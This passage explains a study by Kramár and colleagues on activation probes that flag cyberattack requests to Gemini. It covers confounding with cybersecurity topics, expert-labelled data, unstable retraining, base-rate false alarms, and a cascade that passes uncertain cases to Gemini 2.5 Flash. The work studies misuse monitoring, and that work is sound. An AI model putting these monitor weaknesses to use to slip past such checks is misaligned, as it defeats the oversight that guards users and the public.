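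Several objections to probes matter little here. Google does not need to know whether Gemini uses the information the probe finds, or whether the probe computes part of the answer itself. A confounder is also harmless as long as it keeps predicting attacks.

A probe meant to detect cyberattacks would flag students and defenders if it had learned to recognise the subject of cybersecurity instead. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues included harmless questions that resemble attacks in both the training data and the test data. They could test only the changes in input they had thought of, and their multi-turn conversations were artificial. Because experts labelled the data, the probe learns their idea of an attack, including their mistakes. Retraining a probe from a different random start can also change its performance substantially.

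A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare its target is. Suppose 100 of a million requests are attacks, and the selected probe makes errors at its rates for short prompts and harmless coding requests. It would catch about 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe as a filter and passing uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8 per cent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or the model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.
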